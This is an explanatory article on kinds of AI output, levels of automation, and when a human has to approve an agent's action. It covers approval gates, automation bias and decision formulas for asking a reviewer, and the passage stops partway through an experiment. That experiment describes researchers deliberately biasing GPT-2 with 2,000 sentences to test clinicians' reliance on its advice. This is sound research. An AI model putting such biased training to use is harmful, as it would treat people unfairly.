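# Descriptive, predictive and prescriptive AI outputs, and when a human must approve the action

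## Kinds of AI output and levels of automation

An AI system can describe a situation, predict what will happen, or prescribe what someone should do. Many systems can also carry out the action themselves. These differences affect what a person may reasonably do with an output and whether a human has to approve an action before it is taken.

Take a warehouse that is likely to run out of printer paper. Its stock software could give the buyer, the employee who orders supplies, any of the following:

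- A description: "120 boxes on the shelf; 60 boxes left last week."
- A forecast: "80% chance of an empty shelf by the 14th."
- Advice: "Consider ordering 400 boxes today."
- A command: "Order 400 boxes today."
- An automatic order: the software orders 400 boxes from the supplier, and the buyer finds an entry in the log.

All five can be based on the same stock count and sales records, but they differ in how much thinking they leave to the buyer. If she sees only the count, she has to estimate demand, decide whether an empty shelf matters and choose a quantity. With the advice, she only has to accept or reject it, and she may never look at the count.

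An output *licenses* an action when it is reason enough to take the action without further judgement. The 80% forecast doesn't license an order by itself, because someone still has to know how much an empty shelf and 400 unwanted boxes would each cost.

### Description, prediction and prescription

The terms "descriptive", "predictive" and "prescriptive" are common in business software. *The Analytics Journey* (2010), an article from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, defines the three kinds by technique and by the questions they are used to answer. The article presents IBM's view of the field.

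Descriptive analytics is used to show how a business is performing, with questions such as "What happened?", "How many?" and "Where?". It relies on people to review the data and has no tools for suggesting what to do next. Predictive analytics uses mathematical models of how inputs relate to outcomes to answer questions such as "What could happen?" or "What if these trends continue?". Prescriptive analytics computes a set of good alternative actions from given objectives, requirements and constraints.

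The same split works for AI outputs in general:

- A **descriptive output** is a statement of what is or was the case, such as a flag, a summary or a data match.
- A **predictive output** is an estimate of something not yet known, usually a probability or a score. The unknown thing may already have happened: INFORMS counts "is this transaction fraudulent?" as a predictive question.
- A **prescriptive output** is a statement of what should be done. It is *advice* if the recipient is free to weigh and reject it, and a *command* if the recipient, human or machine, is expected to carry it out.

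IBM's version of prescription covers only advice, since it ends in a set of alternatives. It also requires objectives, which a forecast can do without. Sales records don't show how much the firm minds empty shelves, so somebody has to specify that, and they can get it wrong. According to the article, a company can pursue goals very efficiently even when they rest on a poor understanding of its customers.

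Explanation fits less neatly into these three kinds. INFORMS lists "Why is it happening?" under descriptive analytics and "Why did something happen?" under predictive analytics, but both questions are about the business. For approval, it is usually more useful to ask why the software produced its output. An **explanation** in that sense is an account that someone can use to check or contest an output, and it can accompany any of the three kinds. Suppose the stock software attributes its forecast to a school that has doubled its order every September. A buyer who knows that the school closed in June can then reject the forecast, which she could not have done from the 80% figure alone.

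### From one ladder to four

The **level of automation** is how much of the work a machine does in gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how operators control undersea vehicles remotely and proposed ten ways of dividing the work between operator and computer. According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

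| Level | Who does what | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole task, up to the point where a machine carries it out | The buyer works out the order and types it in |
| 2 | The person asks the computer for options and picks one | She asks for a list of possible orders |
| 3 | The computer offers options | The list appears every morning |
| 4 | The computer offers options and proposes one | The list has one order at the top, marked as best |
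| 5 | The computer chooses an action and performs it if the person approves | The order goes out when she clicks yes |
| 6 | The computer chooses an action and performs it unless the person stops it in time | The order goes out at 6 p.m. unless she cancels |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person | She gets an email after each order |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked | She can look orders up |
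| 9 | The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it | She gets an email about unusual orders only |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without reference to the person | Paper arrives |

Publications describe the levels of automation differently. In the revised list on PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, a machine carries out the operation even at level 1, while in other lists level 1 is purely manual.

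The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for approval. If the buyer is off sick, a level 5 order waits, while a level 6 order goes out. From level 7 to level 9, the computer always acts and only the reporting changes. The ladder therefore mixes who decides with who finds out, and it leaves out where the computer got its information. Some critics also complained that the ladder didn't help anyone design a system, though O'Reilly notes that this was never its purpose in the original report. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

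Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rate automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

Two warehouses show why four separate ratings are more useful than a single scale. In the first, scanners count the boxes and software projects demand, but the buyer chooses the quantity and phones the supplier. In the second, a clerk counts the stock by hand every Friday and types in the number, then a formula picks a quantity and sends the order. On a single scale, the first warehouse looks barely automated and the second looks highly automated. The four ratings also show where each is likely to fail. If the clerk in the second warehouse miscounts, the mistake goes straight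 through to the supplier. The buyer in the first relies on a stock count she has no independent way to check. Levels of automation also need careful choice because, as Parasuraman and colleagues pointed out, automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and it can give them new coordination work.

### Why the kind of output doesn't settle who acts

The kind of output concerns what a statement is about, and the level of automation concerns who does the next piece of work. The two scales therefore don't correspond, and outputs can't be ranked from harmless descriptions to dangerous commands.

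A descriptive output can trigger an automatic action. Suppose the warehouse software has a rule that orders 400 boxes of printer paper whenever the count falls below 100. The only output is the count, but the software spends the money without anyone reviewing the order. The person who wrote the rule decided months earlier how to handle every future shortage, so the software will keep buying printer paper even if the warehouse stops selling it.

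Conversely, a system can hold a command until a person approves it. "Order 400 boxes today" may sit in a queue until the buyer signs it, and if she never does, the system doesn't place the order.

INFORMS reported that firms in 2010 used predictive analytics in real time, for example to identify suspicious transactions, whereas optimisation took too much computing to run on high-volume transactions. Predictions were therefore closer to automatic action than prescriptions were, although the article ranks prescription as the more advanced category. Computing costs have changed a great deal since then, but the kind of output still doesn't show whether a human will review a case, even when a system is said to "only flag cases".

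### Five levels for AI agents

An AI agent is software, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment, such as browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels named after the role of the user. The paper compares the levels using one agent with a fixed model and tools, and one request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the design of the interaction varies.

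1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when asked, or completes a line of code.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading. She can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads, and asks the user which areas of literature to explore further. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take control directly.
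4. **Approver.** The agent shows its plan for information only and contacts the user when it can't proceed alone: it has hit a failure, it needs a password, or a consequential action needs her sign-off. Where a level 3 agent might ask what sort of report she wants, this one has already picked a format and asks her to confirm it.
5. **Observer.** The agent produces the whole report. The user can read activity logs and has an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

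Their main claim is that autonomy, which they define as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement, is a choice separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent stop before every step or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. This seems right, and it means that a model's being good enough doesn't by itself settle whether it should ask before acting.

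Their proposed test for autonomy is slightly at odds with that claim. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that reaches that rate alone counts as level 5. But an agent built to ask permission for everything in ordinary use could also pass the unaided round, so the test appears to measure how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to autonomy.

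Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so an agent at the approver level may get its approvals from another agent. Anyone who wants a *human* to approve has to specify that in addition to the level.

Other scales exist, including one for medicine, and their level numbers are not equivalent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) groups scales by whether they measure the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role, or the user's role. One scale it reproduces puts "AI as a consultant" at level 2, whereas at level 3 of the scale above, the user is the consultant. A claim that a product is "level 3" therefore means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses.

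### In the loop and on the loop

With a **human in the loop**, the action does not happen until a person approves it, as with the warehouse order that waits for the buyer's click. With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as with the order that goes out at 6 p.m. unless the buyer cancels it. If the person does nothing, the action happens only in the second arrangement.

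Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, build this distinction into a scoring scheme for organisations that run their own agents. An agent gets the lowest autonomy score if a human must be in the loop for every action, a middle score if a human is on the loop, and the highest if nobody oversees it in real time. Autonomy is one of twelve dimensions. The scheme separately scores what the agent is authorised to do (from read-only work to executing full transactions) and whether anyone can undo its actions. A top score on any single dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its other scores.

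Under these rules, an agent whose actions are irreversible is in the high-risk tier even if it asks a human before every action. The scheme is a proposal and its cut-offs are matters of judgement, but this rule seems sensible because a person can approve an irreversible action by mistake.

### Confirmation, consent and authorisation

An AI output may have to pass a **gate**, a check that must succeed before the resulting action goes ahead. Some gates, such as a spending cap in the software, involve no human. When a gate requires a person's approval, that approval can mean three different things, which everyday speech tends not to distinguish.

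**Confirmation** is a person's yes to one specific proposed action. The buyer sees "400 boxes from this supplier, £6,000" and clicks yes.

**Consent** is agreement by the person whose money, data, body or rights the action affects. Suppose the supplier offers to ship some of the paper directly to a customer, which would require the software to share the customer's home address. The buyer can't agree to that on the customer's behalf, so the software needs the customer's consent.

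**Authorisation** is permission from whoever has the right to allow the action, who may not be the user. If a firm lets buyers spend up to £5,000, a £6,000 order needs the finance director's approval, even if the buyer has confirmed it.

When someone orders paper for her own flat with her own card, a single click gives confirmation, authorisation and consent, which may be why people rarely separate the three. Inside an organisation, one can be given without another. The buyer can confirm the £6,000 order when nobody has authorised it, and the finance director can authorise it without the customer having consented to anything.

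The approver level of Feng and colleagues combines several of these. A user who signs off on a consequential action confirms that particular action, whereas giving an agent a password only gives it access to an account. The user can also list in advance which actions will need approval, but the list's usefulness depends on how well she predicts what the agent will encounter. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not reliably recognise which ones are consequential. Asking before every action would solve this but constantly interrupt the user, and decision theory offers a formula for when a question is worth the interruption.

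### What automation does to the person who approves

Research on pilots, air-traffic controllers and plant operators gives reasons to doubt that a person asked to approve an AI's proposal will reliably examine it and make up their own mind.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. Both have occurred in experiments. When pilots received false automated alerts to shut off an engine, all of them did so, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. In a simulation with experienced air-traffic controllers, a device that normally identified conflicts between aircraft failed near the end, and considerably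 fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had handled the situation manually.

Parasuraman and Riley treat such cases as "misuse" of automation, or overreliance on it, and link misuse to monitoring failures and biased decisions. In a study of pilots, having a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce the bias, but other research found that holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did.

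A deeper difficulty is that automation can erode the skills operators need when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial processes, pointed out that automating most of a process leaves the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. In studies she cited of operators changing a process to a new setting, experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while with inexperienced operators it swung back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and automation takes away the chances to use them, so a once-experienced operator may perform like a beginner when she has to take over.

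Bainbridge's second irony is that a designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to eliminate them, yet leaves them the tasks that he "cannot think how to automate" (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). Operators can be left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has thought much about supporting. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from watching a process to controlling it, and in an emergency they may have very little. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), published the same year as Bainbridge's paper, described the resulting jobs as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

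Bainbridge's argument can be applied to approval, but with caution. She wrote about industrial plants, and her clearest evidence concerns manual control, which the warehouse buyer doesn't do. That judgement fades in a similar way is an inference. But a buyer who has approved 300 sound orders has not needed to estimate demand herself for a long time, and she may need to for the next one. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents at the approver level. They also observe that an agent that needs only a simple approval to go ahead and earn money poses a similar risk to one that needs none.

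Keeping a person involved can also make results worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that when information is too complex for the user to follow, her interventions may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. They say a developer would have to demonstrate that this is the case, and they think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases.

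## What a forecast needs before it supports an action

Before an 80% chance of an empty shelf by the 14th can justify an order, the buyer needs to know how much an empty shelf would cost and how much unwanted boxes would cost. She also needs to know whether ordering would lower that chance. If the supplier takes three weeks to deliver and the boxes would arrive after the 14th, ordering today leaves the chance at 80%.

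### The effect of the action

A forecast gives P(Y | x), the probability of an outcome Y in cases with features x. A decision needs P(Y | do(a), x), the probability of Y if someone takes action a in such a case. The "do" distinguishes taking an action from observing that somebody took it. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the records may show more deaths among patients who took it, even if it saved lives.

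Suppose two patients each have a 35% risk of a heart attack without treatment. A drug would lower the first patient's risk to 15% and do nothing for the second. An accurate model of untreated risk gives both the same score, so a hospital that treats everyone above a set score will treat either both or neither. The score doesn't measure how much the drug would help each patient.

### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

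Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, give a rule for getting from data to a prescription: choose the action with the lowest expected cost, given the known features of the case. In symbols, choose the a that minimises

E[ c(a; Y(a)) | x ]

Here Y(a) is the outcome that would follow action a, and c is the cost of taking that action and getting that outcome. Y(a) reflects the effect of the action, and c includes the value of the outcomes.

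Suppose a heart attack costs 100 units and the drug costs 10, side effects included.

| | Expected cost without the drug | Expected cost with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| First patient | 0.35 × 100 = 35 | 0.15 × 100 + 10 = 25 |
| Second patient | 0.35 × 100 = 35 | 0.35 × 100 + 10 = 45 |

The rule prescribes the drug only for the first patient. If worse side effects raised the loss from taking the drug to 25 units, the first patient's expected loss with the drug would be 40, and the rule would prescribe it for neither patient, even though the probabilities are the same.

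The rule also needs more than a single best guess. Suppose demand for printer paper is equally likely to be 200 or 400 boxes, each missing box costs the firm £10 and each spare box costs £1. The best guess is 300, but ordering 300 leaves the firm 100 boxes short half the time and 100 over the other half, at an average cost of £550. Ordering 400 costs £100 on average. Bertsimas and Kallus found the same problem in a simulation with five warehouses supplying twelve locations. Decisions based on the best guess of demand stayed above the minimum achievable cost however much data was available, because they ignored the remaining uncertainty. Methods that weighed the costs across many similar past cases approached the minimum. At a media distributor that ships about a billion units a year, the same methods closed 88% of the gap between a baseline and perfect foresight.

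Prices affect demand, unlike the orders in those stocking problems, and Bertsimas and Kallus show that data alone then can't identify the best decision. Each past record contains sales only at the price the firm charged at the time, and many different demand curves fit the same records. In their pricing simulation, a method that ignored the effect of price on demand kept raising the price until nobody bought anything.

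They address this by assuming ignorability, which means that the recorded features include everything that influenced both past decisions and the outcomes. They consider this defensible for managers, who decide on information that a firm can record. It is harder to defend for a doctor, who may treat a patient differently because the patient looks ill in a way that isn't recorded. Choosing some past actions at random would also satisfy the assumption, which is why experiments are useful here.

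### The case against decisions based on prediction alone

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to a class of systems that skip these steps. It defines "predictive optimization" as automated decision-making in which machine learning predicts an individual's future outcome and that prediction determines a decision about them. The paper compiles 47 examples from a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examines eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, child-maltreatment investigations and life insurance.

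"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven recurring flaws in using predictions to make decisions about people. The first is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, partly because a decision can change the predicted outcome. For example, if a court sets a higher bail because a defendant is likely to reoffend, the higher bail may make reoffending more likely.

Choosing an action also requires a way to value the outcomes. A developer has to train the model on something measurable, which may differ from what the decision-maker cares about. The insurer-owned firm Optum sold a tool called ImpactPro to pick patients for a programme for people with high medical needs, but the tool predicted healthcare costs. Cost was a poor measure of need because people with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest. In the terms of the rule above, the cost function c was wrong,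 and better prediction of Y would not have helped.

Other flaws affect the forecast itself. One bail tool drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions, but in some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detained too many people. The remaining flaws on the list are that people's lives are only partly predictable, the tools work better for some groups than others, people lack ways to contest a decision, and people change their behaviour to suit the score.

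Wang and colleagues conclude that a predictive optimisation system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids the flaws they identify. The journal version (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that predictive optimisation also fails "on its own terms", because the systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their sellers promise.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

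An earlier paper, *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015), takes the opposing position that many decisions don't require knowledge of cause and effect, though it accepts that many others do. A policymaker considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is, because umbrellas don't affect the weather.

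They make the distinction precise with a derivative. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both. Then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct payoff from the decision, such as staying dry under an umbrella. Its size depends on Y, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The product on the right is the payoff from changing Y, and calculating that requires causal knowledge. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires only a prediction, because an umbrella doesn't affect the rain and ∂Y/∂X₀ is therefore zero. Whether to do a rain dance is a purely causal question, since the dance has no direct payoff (∂π/∂X₀ is zero).

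Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement among Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Patients spend months recovering, so an operation on someone who dies within the year brings pain and expense for little benefit. They took 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, fitted a model on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery itself may have caused. About 4% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the 1% with the highest predicted risk, the figure was 56% in the paper's text and 43.5% in its results table.

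The example holds up fairly well as an umbrella problem. The paper also considers the objection that the riskiest patients might benefit most from surgery, but signs of need, such as physiotherapy and doctor's visits for joint pain, didn't vary significantly with predicted risk. In the paper's simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to lower-risk patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for others. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. A mortality model can't settle whether that is a good trade, because it can't estimate how bad each outcome is.

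The two sides also disagree about the same cases, since bail and lending are on both lists. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues) estimated that an algorithm could help judges reduce crime in every category while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The judges appeared to err mainly by treating noise as signal.

If a judge is deciding whether to release someone before trial, a forecast of what that person would do if released gives her much of what she needs. If she is deciding how much bail to set, the amount may affect the person's behaviour, in which case a forecast based on past amounts no longer applies. Even for the release decision, the data are incomplete, because nobody observes what detained people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues write that the gains from prediction depend on a clear link between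 prediction and decision, a full account of the payoffs, and unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) calculated returns on prediction tools in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that in each area the benefits came as a "free lunch" for public budgets. The paper is also cautious, treating this result as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, and not necessarily for wider use.

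Putting the burden of proof on developers seems right when the action can change the outcome or when the target is a stand-in for something else. For a true umbrella problem, the developer should be able to meet that burden easily. But requiring proof can delay good tools, and in the meantime people keep making the decisions with their own worse predictions.

### Accurate models that do harm

An accurate model can make outcomes worse, and those worse outcomes can make its predictions look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to restrict it to patients with the best chance of surviving six months, and builds a model that predicts survival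 from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now treats the patients who don't benefit and withholds treatment from those who do.

A made-up example shows what someone monitoring the model would see. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive six months. If the centre stops giving radiotherapy to the fast-growing group, only 25 of those patients survive six months. The slow-growing group still receives radiotherapy, which does not benefit it, and its number of survivors stays at 60.

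A common measure of such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. In this example, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 after 15 extra deaths because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart, as the model predicted.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen for a whole class of models. In their simulations, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 even though the treatment effects were not extreme. The AUC can also fall when a model is useful. If doctors respond to a high-risk score with an effective treatment, fewer high-risk patients have the bad outcome, so their results look more like those of low-risk patients and the AUC drops. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might then withdraw a model that was helping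 patients.

Wang and colleagues cite a tool from the health software company Epic as evidence that prediction has limits. The tool predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study in hospitals measured 0.63. This gap is hard to interpret because, as van Amsterdam and colleagues note, a low AUC after deployment could mean that the model transfers badly to new hospitals, or that staff acted on its warnings and prevented some cases. AUC also doesn't measure whether patients did better.

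Calibration, the other standard check, doesn't solve the problem. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, survival for patients with fast-growing tumours drops from 40% to 25%, so the model would fail a calibration check, but it would also have failed if the new policy had raised survival to 55%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

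The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting in which the old policy treated everyone or no one and the model adds one yes-or-no feature. The paper uses no patient data, so it shows that the harm is possible and how it can stay hidden, but does not estimate how often it occurs. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, survival in that group may worsen as a result. Improvements in ECMO could meanwhile have made these patients good candidates, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer gives them ECMO.

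Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to the model, then comparing their patients' average outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it. This tests the policy of using the model, which is what the hospital must decide on. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) takes the same view of automated decision systems in general.

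### When to act, ask or do nothing

Besides choosing between actions, an AI system that can consult a person can ask first. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), worked out when to ask for LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

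Horvitz assigns a utility to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. Acting is best if she wants the appointment and worst if she doesn't. Asking usually falls in between in both cases, because it is a small nuisance if she wants the appointment and less intrusive than an unwanted calendar if she doesn't. As the probability that she wants the appointment rises, the option with the highest expected utility therefore changes from doing nothing to asking to acting. The probabilities at which it changes depend on the situation. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted calendar is more annoying, and LookOut should need a higher probability before acting. If she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, and the threshold drops.

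LookOut's users were answering questions about their own wishes, on which they are rarely wrong. Someone who approves an AI agent's action has to judge whether the action is right, and can make mistakes in both directions. Extending Horvitz's approach to this case takes six quantities:

- p, the probability that the proposed action is right
- G, the gain if it is right
- L, the loss if it is wrong
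- c, the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay
- d, the reviewer's **catch rate**, the share of harmful proposed actions that she stops
- r, the share of good actions that she wrongly refuses

If doing nothing is worth 0, the expected values are:

- **Act:** pG − (1 − p)L
- **Ask:** p(1 − r)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c
- **Do nothing:** 0

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that asking beats acting when

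(1 − p)dL − prG > c

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents minus the gain she blocks. Asking her is worthwhile if this difference exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time, a mistake costs $1,000, asking a reviewer costs $1, and the reviewer never refuses a good action. A reviewer who catches every mistake prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × $1,000 = $10 per action, for a net gain of $9. A reviewer who catches one mistake in ten prevents an expected loss of $1, which equals the cost of asking, so the net gain is zero.

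Asking must also have a higher expected value than doing nothing, and that depends on G. The table gives the expected value of each option for a large and a small gain.

| | Act | Ask, d = 1 | Ask, d = 0.1 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 50 | 39.5 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 0 |
| G = 5 | −5.05 | 3.95 | −5.05 | 0 |

With a gain of 5, the agent shouldn't act alone, even though it is right 99% of the time. A perfect reviewer makes the action worthwhile. With the weak reviewer, it is better not to act at all, so adding a human approval step doesn't necessarily make an action worth taking.

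Wrong refusals can cancel the benefit of a careful reviewer. With a gain of 50, a reviewer who catches every mistake but also refuses a fifth of the good actions blocks an expected gain of 9.9. Her review is worth 10 − 9.9 − 1 = −0.9, so the firm would do slightly better without her. This is why d alone is not enough to judge a reviewer, because someone who refuses half of all requests at random also catches half the mistakes.

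An organisation can estimate d and r by planting known good and bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many of each the reviewer approves. It would have to repeat the test as requests increase, because people who must approve many requests in a row pay less attention, an effect called approval fatigue. Each extra request adds its own c and may lower d for all the others.

### Irreversible actions

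An action that is harder to reverse has a larger L in the formula. Suppose an agent is right 99% of the time and asking a reviewer costs £1 per order. If the buyer can cancel a wrong order for £20, a perfect reviewer prevents an expected loss of 20p per order, so asking isn't worthwhile. If the supplier refuses returns and the mistake costs £1,000, asking the same reviewer is worthwhile. The break-even loss is £100 for a perfect reviewer and £1,000 for one with a catch rate of 0.1.

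An action can be reversed only if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose the buyer notices nine out of ten wrong orders before the cancellation deadline. The average loss per wrong order is then 0.9 × £20 + 0.1 × £1,000 = £118, of which £100 comes from the orders she misses, and a perfect reviewer is once again just worth the cost. A designer who sets L to £20 because orders can be cancelled will put the approval gate in the wrong place.

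Waiting is also worth more when an action is irreversible. An agent that waits can usually still act later with better information, but it can't undo the deletion of an archive. The formula undervalues waiting because it treats doing nothing as final and gives it a value of 0.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains or loses. If the software shares a customer's home address, the firm may gain the convenience while the customer bears the risk. The firm still needs the customer's consent, even if the total is positive and its own reviewer makes no mistakes.

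The expression (1 − p)dL also leaves out responsibility. A firm may want the finance director to authorise large payments so that someone can answer for them. That can be a good reason to require her approval even when (1 − p)dL is small, but only if she could realistically refuse. If d is close to zero, her approval gives the firm someone to blame but little control over the payment.

The main practical difficulty is that p is often unknown. The result depends on 1 − p, and when p is close to 1, a small change in p changes 1 − p by a large factor. With L = 1,000 and c = 1, a perfect reviewer is worth 49 per action if the agent is right 95% of the time, 9 at 99% and nothing at 99.9%. Distinguishing 99% from 99.9% takes thousands of comparable past actions with known results, and an agent doing something new has none. The agent's stated confidence is also a forecast, and may be as inaccurate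 as the bail tool's forecasts were in places where violent reoffending was rare.

Reviewers can also share the software's errors. A buyer who works from the same wrong stock count as the software will catch almost none of the resulting bad orders, however good she is at catching other mistakes.

### Simpler rules

Because of these difficulties, an organisation may prefer a rule that doesn't require estimating six quantities, such as a fixed confidence threshold ("ask whenever confidence is below 95%"). Horvitz, who let LookOut's users set thresholds directly, pointed out that any such number implies some set of utilities. If the reviewer never refuses good actions, asking is better than acting when 1 − p > c/(dL), so a 95% threshold is correct only if dL is 20 times the cost of asking. An agent that both renames files and pays invoices would need a different threshold for each.

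The alternative is to decide by type of action and ignore p. The 2026 ARC framework comes close to this with its rule that irreversible actions put an agent in the high-risk tier. In effect, the rule depends only on L. It classifies whole agents, so the organisation still has to choose which of their actions go to a reviewer. A strict reading would send the reviewer many trivial actions, because even a routine email can't be unsent.

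A confidence threshold is reasonable for actions that are frequent, easy to reverse and similar to thousands of earlier ones, because the organisation can check p against the record. For rare actions with a large L, always asking a human first is safer, because a small error in p could change the formula's result and the organisation has no record to check p against.

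## An experiment on the wording of AI advice in emergency calls

How often a reviewer catches errors may depend on the wording of the software's output, as well as on her knowledge and attention. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) by presenting a model's output as either a recommendation or a flag.

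### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 lay people through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the participant chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Either mistake can be serious, since a violent patient may injure a medical team and a police visit may endanger a man who is not a threat.

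The summaries described the man as white or African-American, and either identified him as Muslim or didn't mention religion. The researchers assigned these details at random, so the same emergency involved a white man for one participant and an African-American man for another. If participants called the police more often for one group, differences between the emergencies couldn't explain it.

A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 lay people decided without AI. Everyone else saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often whatever the man's race or religion. The researchers used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the biased version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

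Two of the four AI groups saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The other two saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", when the model favoured the police, and no flag when it favoured medical help. Adam and colleagues call the flag descriptive, though a risk of violence is strictly a prediction. Only the recommendation names an action, but participants already had a rule to call the police if there was a risk of violence, so anyone who believed the flag had sufficient grounds to do so.

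### Biased recommendations and biased flags

The first table gives odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between two groups. For instance, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40% of African-American men.

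| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Lay people: African-American or white | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Lay people: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

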